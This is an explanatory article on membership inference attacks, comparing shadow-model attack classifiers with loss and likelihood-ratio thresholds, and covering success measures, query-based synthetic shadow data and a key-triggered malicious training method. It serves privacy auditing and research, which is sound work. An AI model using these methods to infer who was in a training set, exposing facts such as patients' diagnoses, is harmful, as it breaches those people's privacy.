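# Training-Based and Threshold-Based Membership Inference Attacks: Accuracy, Transferability and Computing Cost

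## What is membership inference, and what separates the two kinds of attack?

Membership inference is the attempt to tell whether a given record was in the data used to train a machine-learning model. The attacker has the record and can query the model, but cannot see the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Homer and colleagues, who used the published statistics of a genomics dataset to infer that a particular genome was in it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) then applied it to classifiers, including some they had built with Google's and Amazon's commercial training services.

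The model under attack is called the target model. Records in its training data are members, and all other records are non-members. Most of the research concerns classification models, which return a score vector for each query. The vector gives one probability per class, such as 0.9 for "cat" and the remaining 0.1 spread over other animals. The attacker uses this output to decide whether a record is a member. In a training-based attack, the attacker trains a second model, the attack classifier, to label records as member or non-member. In a threshold-based attack, the attacker reduces the output to a single number, the membership score, and compares it with a cut-off.

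Membership inference attacks also have benign uses. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the de facto standard for privacy audits, and researchers use them to test "machine unlearning", the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model.

### The membership game

Researchers define the task as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. Most later versions build on the experiment in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017). The version in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) runs as follows.

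1. The challenger draws a training set from some population of records and trains the target model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population, making sure that it is not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands this record, with its true label, to the attacker.
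4. The attacker queries the target model, may also draw other records from the population, and answers "member" or "non-member". The attacker wins if the answer matches the coin.

Both records come from the same population, which makes the game a test of the model. If the members were all patients from one hospital and the non-members all came from another, an attacker could win by looking at the records without using the model. With a common source, the record alone carries essentially no clue, and any success above 50% measures how much the model reveals about membership. Yeom and colleagues drew the tails record from the whole population, including the training set, so that an attacker could not gain an advantage even by knowing which records were more likely to be sampled.

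The attacker in this game has black-box access, which means they can submit records to the model and receive score vectors but can't see its internal parameters. In *SoK* (2022), a survey of such privacy games, the attacker also knows the training algorithm, the data distribution and the size of the training set. Real attackers must instead rely on auxiliary data, which are their own records, ideally from the same source as the training data.

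Membership inference can reveal private information. Shokri and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a research team trains a model to work out the right dose of a medicine, using the clinical records of people with a certain disease. Because everyone in the training set has the disease, someone who holds a patient's record and learns that it was in the training data also learns the patient's diagnosis, even if the record doesn't mention it.

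Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich and colleagues published a study in *Nature* in June 2026 that covered seven large datasets of medical images, electrocardiograms and health records. According to 赵 (2026), in *医疗AI模型存在隐私风险*, they found that an attacker could identify some individual patients almost without error, and that people with rare diseases, ethnic minorities and poorer patients were at higher risk than others. Earlier studies had mostly assessed whole datasets, but an average can hide a small group of highly exposed people, which also matters when choosing a measure.

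### Why overfitting gives members away

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters until its loss on the training records is small. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Modern networks have enough parameters to memorise individual records, and, as Hu and colleagues point out, training goes over the same records tens or hundreds of times. The model therefore tends to assign a higher probability to the true class for members than for comparable records outside the training set. When the difference is large, the model overfits. Overfitting is usually measured by the train-test gap, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data.

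Yeom and colleagues showed that the advantage of one crude attack equals the gap between the target model's training and test accuracy. The attacker calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly, and a non-member otherwise. The share of members labeled as members is then the model's training accuracy, and the share of non-members wrongly labeled as members is its test accuracy. The attacker's advantage is the difference between these two shares. A classifier with a wide gap therefore leaks membership to anyone who can query it and knows the records' correct labels.

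An attacker who also looks at the probabilities can do better than the correctness rule. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Its test accuracy was 92%, 8 percentage points below its training accuracy. On an even mix of members and non-members, the correctness rule would be right 54% of the time (half, plus half that 8-point gap), while a cut-off on the loss was right 60% of the time. Such a model also classifies most non-members correctly, but often with less confidence, and the correctness rule doesn't use that difference.

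Reducing overfitting generally reduces the leak. In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) trained image classifiers of one architecture in different ways and attacked each of them. Their plainest model had 100% training accuracy and 77% test accuracy, a gap of 23 points, and the attack identified 19.6% of its members while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand. When they trained on cropped, mirrored, partly erased and otherwise altered copies of the images, the gap shrank to about 6 points and the attack identified only 0.18% of members. But the size of the gap doesn't fully predict the attack's success. A model trained with mirrored copies alone had a wider gap than the plainest model, at 26 points, yet the attack identified only 4.5% of its members.

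A model can leak membership without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues constructed a malicious training algorithm that adds, for every training record, an artificial input whose label depends on a secret key. Anyone with the key can query those inputs and determine membership almost perfectly, yet the model performs nearly as well on new data as one trained normally. Hu and colleagues report that, without such tampering, Long and colleagues could identify particular vulnerable records in models whose train-test gap was below 1%.

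### Two questions that the names run together

The terms "training-based" and "threshold-based" come from *Adapting Membership Inference Attacks to GNN for Graph Classification* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a study of attacks on graph neural networks that classify whole graphs, such as protein structures. Surveys tend to use other words for much the same division. Hu and colleagues use "binary classifier based" and "metric based", which other writers shorten to "classifier-based" and "metric-based". Rahmani and colleagues use "NN-based" (for neural network) instead of "training-based".

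Wu and colleagues built one attack of each kind. Their training-based attacker trains a shadow model, which imitates the target and whose members the attacker knows, and then trains an attack classifier on the shadow model's outputs. Their threshold-based attacker trains nothing. The two attacks differ in two separate choices. One is whether the attacker trains extra models to learn how members and non-members behave, and the other is whether the final rule is a learned classifier or a cut-off. An attacker can train a hundred shadow models and still use a cut-off as the final rule, and several of the best-known attacks do something similar.

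Papers define these attacks in conflicting ways because the usual names don't make clear which of the two choices they refer to. *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (2025) defines metric-based attacks as those that need no shadow models, and *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) likewise describes them as working without auxiliary models. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) instead divides attacks into "statistics-based" and "classifier-based", and its statistics-based group includes attacks that train shadow models to adjust the threshold for each record. Such attacks count as threshold attacks under this definition but not under the first two, so any claim that threshold attacks need little computation depends on which definition the writer is using.

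Chen and colleagues offer a cleaner way to take attacks apart. They write every attack as

membership score = C(v(x, f; K))

where x is the record and f the target model. The function v is what the attacker measures: the full score vector, a single number such as the loss, or a number that the attacker has corrected for how hard the record is. K is the outside knowledge that goes into the measurement, typically auxiliary data, which the attacker may use directly as a sample of non-members or may use to train shadow models. C is the decision rule, which can be a trained classifier, one fixed threshold, a threshold that varies from record to record, or something more exotic. The question about extra models concerns K, and the question about the final rule concerns C.

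The table applies this to four attacks. The plain loss threshold is the simplest attack in wide use. The class-specific version sets a separate cut-off for each class, since a loss that is low for one class may be ordinary for another. LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack), from Carlini and colleagues, compares how likely the observed loss would be with and without the record in the training data.

| Attack | What the attacker measures | Outside knowledge | Extra models? | Final rule |
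|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | Loss on the record | Typical loss of the training data | No | One cut-off |
| Class-specific threshold | One number, such as the loss or an entropy | Auxiliary data, to train a shadow model | Yes | One cut-off per class |
| Shadow attack (Shokri and colleagues) | Full score vector and true label | Auxiliary data, to train shadow models | Yes | Attack classifier |
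| LiRA (Carlini and colleagues) | Likelihood ratio of the loss | Auxiliary data, to train shadow models | Yes | One cut-off on the ratio |

It is more useful to classify attacks by their final decision rule, which makes only the shadow attack training-based. LiRA is then a threshold-based attack, in a separate subgroup of calibrated attacks. In these, the attacker first trains extra models to learn what value is normal for each record, and only then applies a cut-off. This can be described as a corrected score with a fixed threshold or a plain score with a threshold that varies by record. The two descriptions are equivalent because a score exceeds a record's threshold exactly when the score minus that threshold exceeds zero.

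The table omits one combination, an attack classifier without shadow models. This attack is possible in principle if the attacker already knows some of the members and can train the classifier on the target model's outputs. Hu and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues assumed such knowledge for an attack that also uses the model's parameters, and that critics found the assumption too strong.

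The two kinds of attack differ in where the score comes from. In a training-based attack, a model learns from examples how to combine the outputs, while in a threshold-based attack, a person chooses the formula. Both can use a cut-off. An attack classifier outputs its confidence that the record is a member, and normally answers "member" when that number is above 0.5. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) varied this cut-off for the shadow attack, as one would vary a threshold on the loss. Sometimes the classifier learns only a cut-off. *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (2024) examined attacks on published counts of people's locations, with noise added for privacy. An attack classifier trained on 2,000 simulated sets of counts had essentially learned a one-threshold rule, and a threshold that the researchers derived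 by hand was more accurate by one or two percentage points.

### How to measure success

Nearly every measure of an attack uses two rates. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of members that the attack labels as members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. An attack that guesses at random has a TPR equal to its FPR.

**Accuracy** is the share of records that the attack labels correctly. Researchers nearly always report it on a balanced test, with half members and half non-members, where it equals (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 and guessing scores 50%. Some papers instead report Yeom and colleagues' membership advantage, TPR − FPR, which gives the same information on a scale where guessing scores zero.

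Carlini and colleagues object to accuracy because it is an average. In their example, one attack identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses on the rest, while another is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same accuracy, but the first is a serious breach for a few people and the second is useless. The problem also arises in practice. The loss threshold on their CIFAR-10 model had 60% accuracy, but it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where its predictions of membership should be most reliable. It was always right that the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. Its accuracy therefore came from identifying non-members, which is rarely what an attacker wants.

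For any attack that produces a score, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The **AUC**, or area under the curve, equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is convenient for comparisons because it does not depend on a choice of threshold. However, it averages the TPR over all false positive rates, and half of that range is above 50%, where no sensible attacker would work.

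Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the **TPR at a low FPR**, which is the share of members an attack identifies when its FPR is fixed at 0.1%, or even 0.001%. This has become the usual measure for audits, and it suits cases where a false accusation is harmful. At an FPR of 0.1%, the loss threshold identified no members. Chen and colleagues add a measure for the opposite case, such as a copyright owner who would rather check some false alarms than miss any of her works in a training set. They measure the share of non-members an attack can rule out while still identifying 99.9% of members.

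None of these numbers tells an attacker how far to believe a particular "member" verdict. That is the job of **precision**, the share of records labelled as members that really are members. It depends on the prior p, the share of members among all the records that the attacker tests:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

A balanced test sets p to one half, which is seldom realistic. Jayaraman and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, where the training set holds the patients admitted to a hospital and the non-members are the rest of the city.

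*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) shows how the precision of the same attack on the same model depends on the share of records that are members. Its example is a result of Shokri and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, where the attack had a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 3.06%. If half of 10,000 records are members, the attack correctly labels 4,950 of them and wrongly flags 153 non-members, for a precision of 97%. If only a tenth are members, it finds 990 of the 1,000 but flags 275 of the 9,000 non-members, and precision falls to 78%. At one member in a hundred, precision would be about 25%.

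Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as reliable only if its precision is at least 95% at a prior of 10%, arguing that anything less leaves the person concerned with plausible deniability. Of the 61 pairings of attack and dataset they reviewed, 16 met this standard. The count is low partly because the older attacks were designed for high accuracy, and a stricter threshold might have made them more precise but identified fewer members. The standard is still demanding. By the formula, an attack with an FPR of 0.1% has to identify at least 17% of all members to meet it.

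The remaining common measure is **F1**, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An attack can reach an F1 of about 0.67 on a balanced test without using the model at all. If it calls every record a member, its recall is 1 and its precision is the proportion of members, which is one half, so its F1 is 2 · 0.5 · 1 / 1.5 = 2/3. Wu and colleagues report that their attacks reach an F1 over 0.7 in most cases and count this as high performance. If half of the tested records were members, 0.7 is barely better than calling every record a member. F1 can also understate how harmful an attack is. An attack that identifies 2% of the members and never labels a non-member as a member has an F1 of 0.04, even though it exposes those members with certainty.

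## How does a training-based attack work?

An attack classifier learns from score vectors labeled "member" or "non-member". The attacker can't label the target model's score vectors without knowing which records are its members, so Shokri and colleagues used score vectors from shadow models, whose members the attacker does know. If the shadow models behave like the target, a classifier that can identify their members should also be able to identify the target's.

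### The shadow-model pipeline

For each shadow model, the attacker draws two sets of equal size from the auxiliary data, with no records in common. They train the shadow model on the first set and hold back the second. Then they query the model with both sets and store each score vector with the record's true class and whether the record was in the training set. After repeating this for every shadow model, the attacker groups the stored vectors by true class and trains one attack classifier per class. In the pseudocode, x is a record, y its true class and f the target model.

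```
for i = 1 to k:
    draw disjoint sets In and Out, of equal size, from the auxiliary data
    train shadow model s_i on In
    for each (x, y) in In:   store (y, s_i(x), "member")
    for each (x, y) in Out:  store (y, s_i(x), "non-member")

for each class c:
    train attack classifier a_c on the stored vectors with y = c

to test a record (x, y):
    return a_y(f(x))
```

The attacker trains a separate classifier for each class because the score vectors depend heavily on the true class. A model that often confuses cats with dogs will give most cat photos a noticeable dog score, whether or not it trained on them.

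Suppose a target model sorts photos into cats, dogs and foxes, and the attacker has a collection of such photos. One cat photo is in the training set of the first shadow model, which returns (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) for it. The same photo is in the held-back set of the second shadow model, which returns (0.81, 0.15, 0.04). The attacker labels the first vector a member and the second a non-member, and trains the attack classifier for cats on thousands of such vectors. The attacker then queries the target model with the cat photo they are interested in and gets (0.96, 0.03, 0.01). The attack classifier turns this into a membership probability of, say, 0.88, and the attacker concludes that the photo was in the training data. The probability is below 1 because the shadow models also gave a score of 0.96 to some easy cat photos they had not been trained on.

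The attacker should train the shadow models the same way as the target. This is easy if they know the target's architecture and training algorithm. If a commercial service built the target, they can pay the same service to build the shadow models without knowing how it works internally. Shokri and colleagues did this with Google's service. They trained between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset, and their attack classifiers were small networks with one hidden layer of 64 units.

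### When the attacker has no data

Shokri and colleagues also showed how to make shadow data without real records, by searching for inputs that the target classifies with confidence. The attacker picks a class, fills in a record at random and queries the target. They then change randomly chosen features and query again, keeping the new version if the score for the chosen class hasn't fallen. Once that class has the highest score, and the score is above a set minimum, the attacker adds the record to the synthetic dataset with a probability equal to the score, and otherwise keeps searching.

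The researchers tried this on shopping records, each of which lists whether a customer had bought each of 600 products. The search began by changing 128 features at a time and halved that number after ten rejections in a row, down to a minimum of four. The target model is fairly confident about every synthetic record, and the attacker puts these records in both the training sets and the held-back sets of the shadow models. The attack classifier therefore has to learn some difference between members and non-members other than whether the prediction is confident.

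The method took an average of 156 queries to produce each synthetic record, so the 30,000 records in the experiment would have taken about 4.7 million. *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang et al., 2019) points out that so many queries could alert the service, and that the method is efficient enough only for yes-or-no features. The attack's precision was also below 0.1 for a few rare classes, each with less than 0.6% of the target's training data, because the search could hardly find convincing examples of them.

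An attacker who knows some statistics about the population can instead create synthetic records by drawing each feature separately at its usual frequency. If 3% of customers buy a product, about 3% of the synthetic customers do too. This method needs no queries to the target but ignores which products people buy together. Against a shopping model trained by Google's service, the attack's precision was 0.94 with real shadow data, 0.90 with data from the search and 0.80 with data from the statistics. But the search-based attack found only 53% of the members, while the other two found 99%.

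### Simpler versions

Salem and colleagues reduced the procedure to one shadow model and one attack classifier. The classifier receives only the three largest scores, sorted from high to low, or both scores if the target has two classes. In the invented example, a cat photo with the scores (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) and a dog photo with the scores (0.03, 0.96, 0.01) become the same input. One classifier can therefore serve all classes, and the attacker doesn't need to know the record's true class. However, the sorted scores don't show whether the target's prediction is correct. If the target gives a dog photo a cat score of 0.96, the photo is probably a non-member, but its sorted scores look like a member's.

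This loss did little harm in their tests. On CIFAR-100, the simplified attack matched the original, which used ten shadow models and a hundred attack classifiers. Using ten shadow models instead of one made no significant difference on the four datasets where they tried it. But Shokri and colleagues held that more shadow models make the attack more accurate, and *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) still says many are typically necessary.

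The two findings are compatible if the number of attack classifiers matters. In the smallest CIFAR-100 experiment of Shokri and colleagues, each shadow model had 4,600 training images and 4,600 held-out images, so one shadow model would have supplied 9,200 score vectors. A single classifier could learn from all of them, while each of the hundred per-class classifiers would get an average of only 92. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) describes a compromise in which the attacker trains one classifier for all classes and gives it the true class as an extra input.

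Wu and colleagues also kept only the top k scores in their attack on graph classifiers, but they did so to make the attack work across datasets. Their datasets have between 2 and 37 classes, and an attack classifier built for 37 scores can't take a vector of 2 as input. If the attacker shortens the longer vectors to the length of the shorter ones, they can use a shadow model trained on one dataset to attack a target model trained on another.

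Shortening the vectors does not seem to weaken the attack. Wu and colleagues compared full vectors with the top ten and the top three scores on their 37-class dataset, using target models of six depths. They recommend shortening because using the top ten scores often gave the best results, but the F1 scores for any one model differed by at most 0.013, about as much as the results varied between runs.

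### What a classifier can use that one number cannot

A loss threshold uses only the score for the true class. Suppose the target returns (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) for one cat photo and (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) for another. Both have a loss of about 0.36, so any threshold on the loss treats them alike. An attack classifier can treat them differently if the shadow models' members tended to produce one pattern and their non-members the other. The classifier loses this advantage when the target has only two classes, because the second score is always one minus the first. Using the top three scores worked about as well as using 37, so most of the useful information in these vectors is probably in the few largest scores.

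Richer inputs can make the attack classifier more accurate. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) uses gradients, which an attacker can compute only with access to the model's parameters. The gradient of the loss on a record measures how much, and in which direction, the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training reduces the loss on members, which pushes their gradients towards zero. Non-members don't directly influence training, so their gradients tend to look different even when the model classifies them well.

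A network with millions of parameters produces millions of gradient values per record. Nasr and colleagues therefore built an attack classifier with a separate component for each layer's gradients. They separated the layers because the early ones detect simple features and reveal less about particular records. Other components process the layers' activations (their intermediate outputs), the score vector, the true class and the loss, and a final network combines everything into one membership score. The attack needed the gradients, because activations alone did no better than the model's output. For attackers who know none of the target's members, the researchers trained a network without membership labels to compress each record's measurements into one number, then sorted the numbers into two clusters.

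An attack can also use how a record's loss changes during training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) observed in *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* that a member and a non-member can reach the same small loss in different ways. A non-member with a small loss is usually an easy record whose loss was already low early in training, while the model may have learned the member only gradually.

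An attacker normally sees only the finished target model, so Liu and colleagues approximate its training history by distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce the target's score vectors on auxiliary data. The attacker saves a copy of the new model after each epoch, or pass through the data, and computes the record's loss on every copy. The attack classifier takes these losses and the loss on the target itself as input. To get training examples for the classifier, the attacker distils a shadow model in the same way. The attacker could record the shadow model's real history instead, but a distilled history is easier to compare with the target's distilled history.

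Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *SeqMIA* that shuffling the losses did not change this classifier's performance, so it was not using their order. The order carries information because members' losses fluctuate less than non-members' from one epoch to the next. Li and colleagues therefore compute several measures, such as the loss and the entropy, on each saved copy and feed them, in order, to a recurrent network, which is designed for sequences.

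Text also gives a classifier more information to use, because a language model makes a prediction for every token (a word or part of a word). Threshold attacks must reduce these predictions to one number, often an average. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) instead compute 154 numbers per token, many of which compare a fine-tuned target with the same model before fine-tuning. A small transformer learns how much weight to give each position. It reached an AUC of 0.925, compared with 0.875 for a simpler network that received averages over the text.

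Ilić and colleagues present their attack as one that needs no shadow models. The attacker still fine-tunes public models on chosen texts to obtain labelled examples, and these models serve much the same purpose. But they don't have to imitate any particular target, so the attacker can train the classifier once and reuse it. Other recent attacks on text still use shadow models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes one with three shadow models, 46 measurements per text and an attack classifier made of decision trees.

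### What can go wrong

An attack classifier may fail because the attacker has set it up badly. Song and Mittal warn that a poor choice of hyperparameters, such as the number of hidden layers or the learning rate, can make a target look safer than it is. They re-examined two defences that had held attack classifiers to 50% to 52% accuracy, and their threshold attacks reached 59% to 74% on the same models. Bad settings may not explain the whole gap, because both defences were designed to fool an attack classifier. One, MemGuard, adds noise to the score vector so that such a classifier returns exactly 0.5.

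The classifier may also have too little training data. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) reports that the attacker's success fell by an average of 12.4% against one network architecture and 4.2% against another when the attacker had only a quarter or an eighth as much shadow data as the target had training data. The variety of the data also matters. Ilić and colleagues compared training their classifier on 18,000 samples from a single combination of model and dataset with training it on 600 samples from each of 30 combinations. On new combinations, the AUC was 0.796 with the single source and 0.860 with the varied ones, because the classifier trained on one source had partly learned patterns specific to that model.

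A shadow model that differs too much from the target gives the classifier misleading examples. Salem and colleagues found that halving or doubling the shadow network's settings lowered precision and recall by only a few points, and sometimes even a shadow model trained on a different kind of data worked. But the attack did poorly when the shadow model was a different type of classifier from the target, such as a random forest (a large set of decision trees) used to imitate a neural network. To address this, they trained several types of shadow model on the same data and pooled all the labelled vectors, so that at least one type was likely to match the target.

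Classes missing from the attacker's data cause a more basic problem. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) tested LiRA with shadow models that had never seen the class being attacked. These models give that class a probability of almost zero, so even an ordinary score from the target looks like evidence of membership, and the attack produces many false positives. Training one attack classifier per class would not help, because the attacker would have no examples with which to train the classifier for the missing class.

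Even well-matched shadow models show only how models generally behave on members and non-members. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) criticises ordinary shadow training for ignoring the particular target model, which the attacker can query from the start. Instead, it proposes training the extra models to mimic the target's outputs.

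## How does a threshold-based attack work, and where does the threshold come from?

A threshold-based attacker must choose a membership score and a threshold. If the score is the loss and the threshold is 0.2, the attacker classifies a cat photo with a loss of 0.04 as a member and one with a loss of 0.5 as a non-member.

### The membership scores

The table lists the common scores, mostly as Song and Mittal define them. pᵢ is the probability that the target gives to class i, y is the record's true class, and log is the natural logarithm. The last two columns give each score when the target outputs the probabilities (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), for a record from the first class and a record from the second class, respectively.

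| Score | Formula | Sign of a member | First class true | Second class true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 if p_y is the largest pᵢ, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence | p_y | High | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Loss | −log p_y | Low | 0.11 | 2.66 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | Low | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Modified entropy | −(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ pᵢ log(1 − pᵢ), summing over the wrong classes | Low | 0.017 | 4.55 |

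Confidence and loss give the same attack because each determines the other. A confidence of at least 0.90 is a loss of at most 0.11. Whether the prediction is correct is a much coarser signal, and how much accuracy an attacker gives up by using it depends on the target. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) attacked a large image classifier they had trained on half of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. The correctness rule was right 76.3% of the time, and a threshold on the loss was right 90.4% of the time. When they trained the same network on heavily cropped and mirrored copies of the photographs, the gap nearly closed, with accuracies of 65.4% and 68.0%.

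Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. Training pushes the score vectors of members towards a probability of 1 for a single class, which gives an entropy of zero. But like the sorted scores in the simplified shadow attack, entropy doesn't depend on which class is correct, so it can't distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct prediction. In the example, entropy is 0.39 whether the target assigns 90% probability to the right class or to a wrong one.

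Song and Mittal designed modified entropy to tell these cases apart. The score falls as the probability of the true class rises, and rises with the probability of any wrong class. Ordinary entropy doesn't behave this way because its function, −x log x, rises and then falls as x goes from 0 to 1. Song and Mittal replaced it with −(1 − x) log x for the true class, which only falls, and −x log(1 − x) for the others, which only rises. If the second class is true in the example, the low probability of the true class adds 2.47 to the score and the 0.90 on the wrong class adds 2.07.

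Modified entropy was more accurate than entropy on all five undefended models tested, by between 0.3 and 16.5 percentage points. But it was within half a point of plain confidence on four of the models and only 1.8 points better on the fifth. Most of the benefit seems to come from using the true class, with the remaining probabilities adding little.

An attacker who doesn't know the true class can't compute most of these scores. Salem and colleagues point out that labels can be hard to get in biomedical settings. Their simplest attack uses only the largest probability in the model's output, and it reached an AUC above 0.8 on several datasets. Entropy and the standard deviation of the probabilities did about as well, but none of the three measures can separate confident wrong predictions from confident correct ones.

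The attacker can also query the target more than once per record. In the Merlin attack, Jayaraman and colleagues add a little random noise to the record 100 times, and the membership score is the share of noisy copies whose loss is higher than the original's. Training tends to leave a member near a local minimum of the loss, where almost any change raises the loss, while noise is about as likely to lower a non-member's loss as to raise it. On the Purchase-100X shopping records, the average share was 0.57 for members and 0.52 for non-members, so the two groups overlapped heavily. With a threshold of 0.88, however, 93% of the records that Merlin flagged were members, compared with at most 73% for any threshold on the loss itself, when half of the tested records were members. At that 0.88 threshold, Merlin found only about one member in a thousand.

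Combining the two scores raised the precision to 98%, while finding a similarly small number of members. The combined attack, called Morgan, classifies a record as a member only if its loss lies between a lower and an upper threshold. The lower threshold excludes records with extremely small losses because they may simply be easy for the model, in which case noise would raise their loss whether or not they were in the training data.

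### The case for a threshold on the loss

A result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, shows when a threshold is the best possible rule. Suppose the attacker knows how likely every possible observation is for members and for non-members. Of all rules with the same FPR, the one with the highest TPR flags a record when the likelihood ratio

P(observation | member) / P(observation | non-member)

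is above some cut-off. If the observation is the loss, and the ratio falls steadily as the loss grows, this is the same as flagging every record whose loss is below a threshold.

Yeom and colleagues derived the threshold for linear regression, assuming that the model's errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose a model predicts house prices with a standard error of $10,000 on its training data and $20,000 on new houses. By their formula, an error smaller than about $13,600 is more likely to come from a member than a non-member. About 83% of members and 50% of non-members have errors that small, so the attack is right 66% of the time on a balanced test. If the attacker knows only the standard error on the training data, Yeom and colleagues suggest using it as the threshold, which lowers the accuracy only to 65%.

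For models in general, the attacker doesn't know the two distributions. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, showed that the likelihood-ratio test in the membership game reduces to a constant threshold on the loss, but only approximately, for large datasets and under assumptions that may fail in practice. They use this result to explain why loss thresholds work well, and state that it doesn't guarantee the thresholds are optimal.

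Sablayrolles and colleagues had earlier reached a stronger conclusion, that the best attack depends on the model only through its loss. It would follow that an attacker who can read the parameters has no advantage over one who can only query the model. They make two main assumptions:

- Each record enters the training set independently, with the same probability λ.
- Training is random, and it ends at parameters θ with a probability proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the total loss on the training set.

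The number T is a "temperature", and a higher T makes the outcome of training more random. When T is close to zero, training nearly always finds the parameters with the lowest loss.

To see why only the loss matters, hold the rest of the training set fixed and compare training with and without one record. Adding the record adds its loss ℓ to L, which multiplies the probability of ending at θ by exp(−ℓ/T). The probabilities must still sum to one, so they have to be divided by the average of this factor over all the models that training without the record could have produced. Everything else cancels, and what remains is

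log [ P(θ | record in) / P(θ | record out) ] = (τ − ℓ) / T

where τ is, roughly, the typical loss on this record among models that never saw it. The parameters appear only through ℓ. If the loss is below τ, the record is more likely to be a member than the attacker thought before querying the model.

For example, suppose the temperature T is 1, the typical loss is 0.7 and the target's loss is 0.1. The logarithm of the ratio is then 0.6, which raises a prior membership probability of 50% to about 65%. If T were 0.1, the same losses would raise it to 99.8%. A higher T means more randomness in training, which makes members harder to identify.

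τ differs from record to record, so the theorem doesn't show that one threshold for all records is optimal. Sablayrolles and colleagues must also assume that τ is constant to get the plain loss threshold. Without this assumption, an attacker has to estimate τ for each record from extra models, as the calibrated attacks do. Rahmani and colleagues call these attacks "adaptive threshold-based".

Sablayrolles and colleagues also use the result to argue that the attack classifier in the shadow attack of Shokri and colleagues essentially learns a threshold on the loss. They argue that this is less reliable than thresholding the loss directly, because the classifier has to learn both the logarithm and the threshold from the raw probabilities.

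### What the parameters can add

The theorem influenced later research. For example, Jebreel and colleagues cite the claim that the best strategy depends mainly on the loss as one reason for considering only black-box attacks. But the theorem relies heavily on the second assumption, and *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) argues that this assumption is wrong for most models.

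Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on a batch of records. The distribution exp(−L/T) describes a special variant, in which the steps shrink towards zero and the algorithm adds carefully designed noise. Ordinary training takes a limited number of larger steps, and Suri and colleagues derived a different formula for it. Besides the loss, their formula contains the record's gradient and the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. The two most important added terms measure how far the record would move the parameters and whether it would move them in the same direction as the rest of the training data. An attacker can't compute either term from the model's outputs.

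The researchers turned the formula into an attack and tested it on small models. On shopping records, the attack reached an AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.644 for LiRA and 0.531 for the plain loss threshold. At an FPR of 0.1%, it found 7.5% of the members, while LiRA found 1.0%. On images, it had no clear advantage over LiRA. LiRA had the higher AUC on models trained to tell odd from even handwritten digits (0.568 against 0.542), and on photos of clothing the difference was within the variation between runs.

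This attack also requires the attacker to know every other record in the training set, and it performs much worse without that knowledge. To check whether this knowledge explains the attack's success, Suri and colleagues compared it with a black-box attack that had the same knowledge, on a version of the shopping data with fewer training records. The AUC was 0.791 with the parameters and 0.737 without them, which suggests that the parameters help. An auditor who has the training set can use this advantage, but an outside attacker almost never can. The new formula also relies on its own assumptions, including that removing one record leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged, and computing with the Hessian required too much computation for large networks.

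Sablayrolles and colleagues had already found a case where parameters helped. They trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to tell trucks from boats. Their attack checks whether the target's parameters have moved in the direction that training on the record would push them. In the smallest experiment, this attack was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the loss threshold. This is consistent with their theorem, which compares attackers who both know the exact τ for each record. In practice nobody knows τ exactly, and the parameters can partly make up for that.

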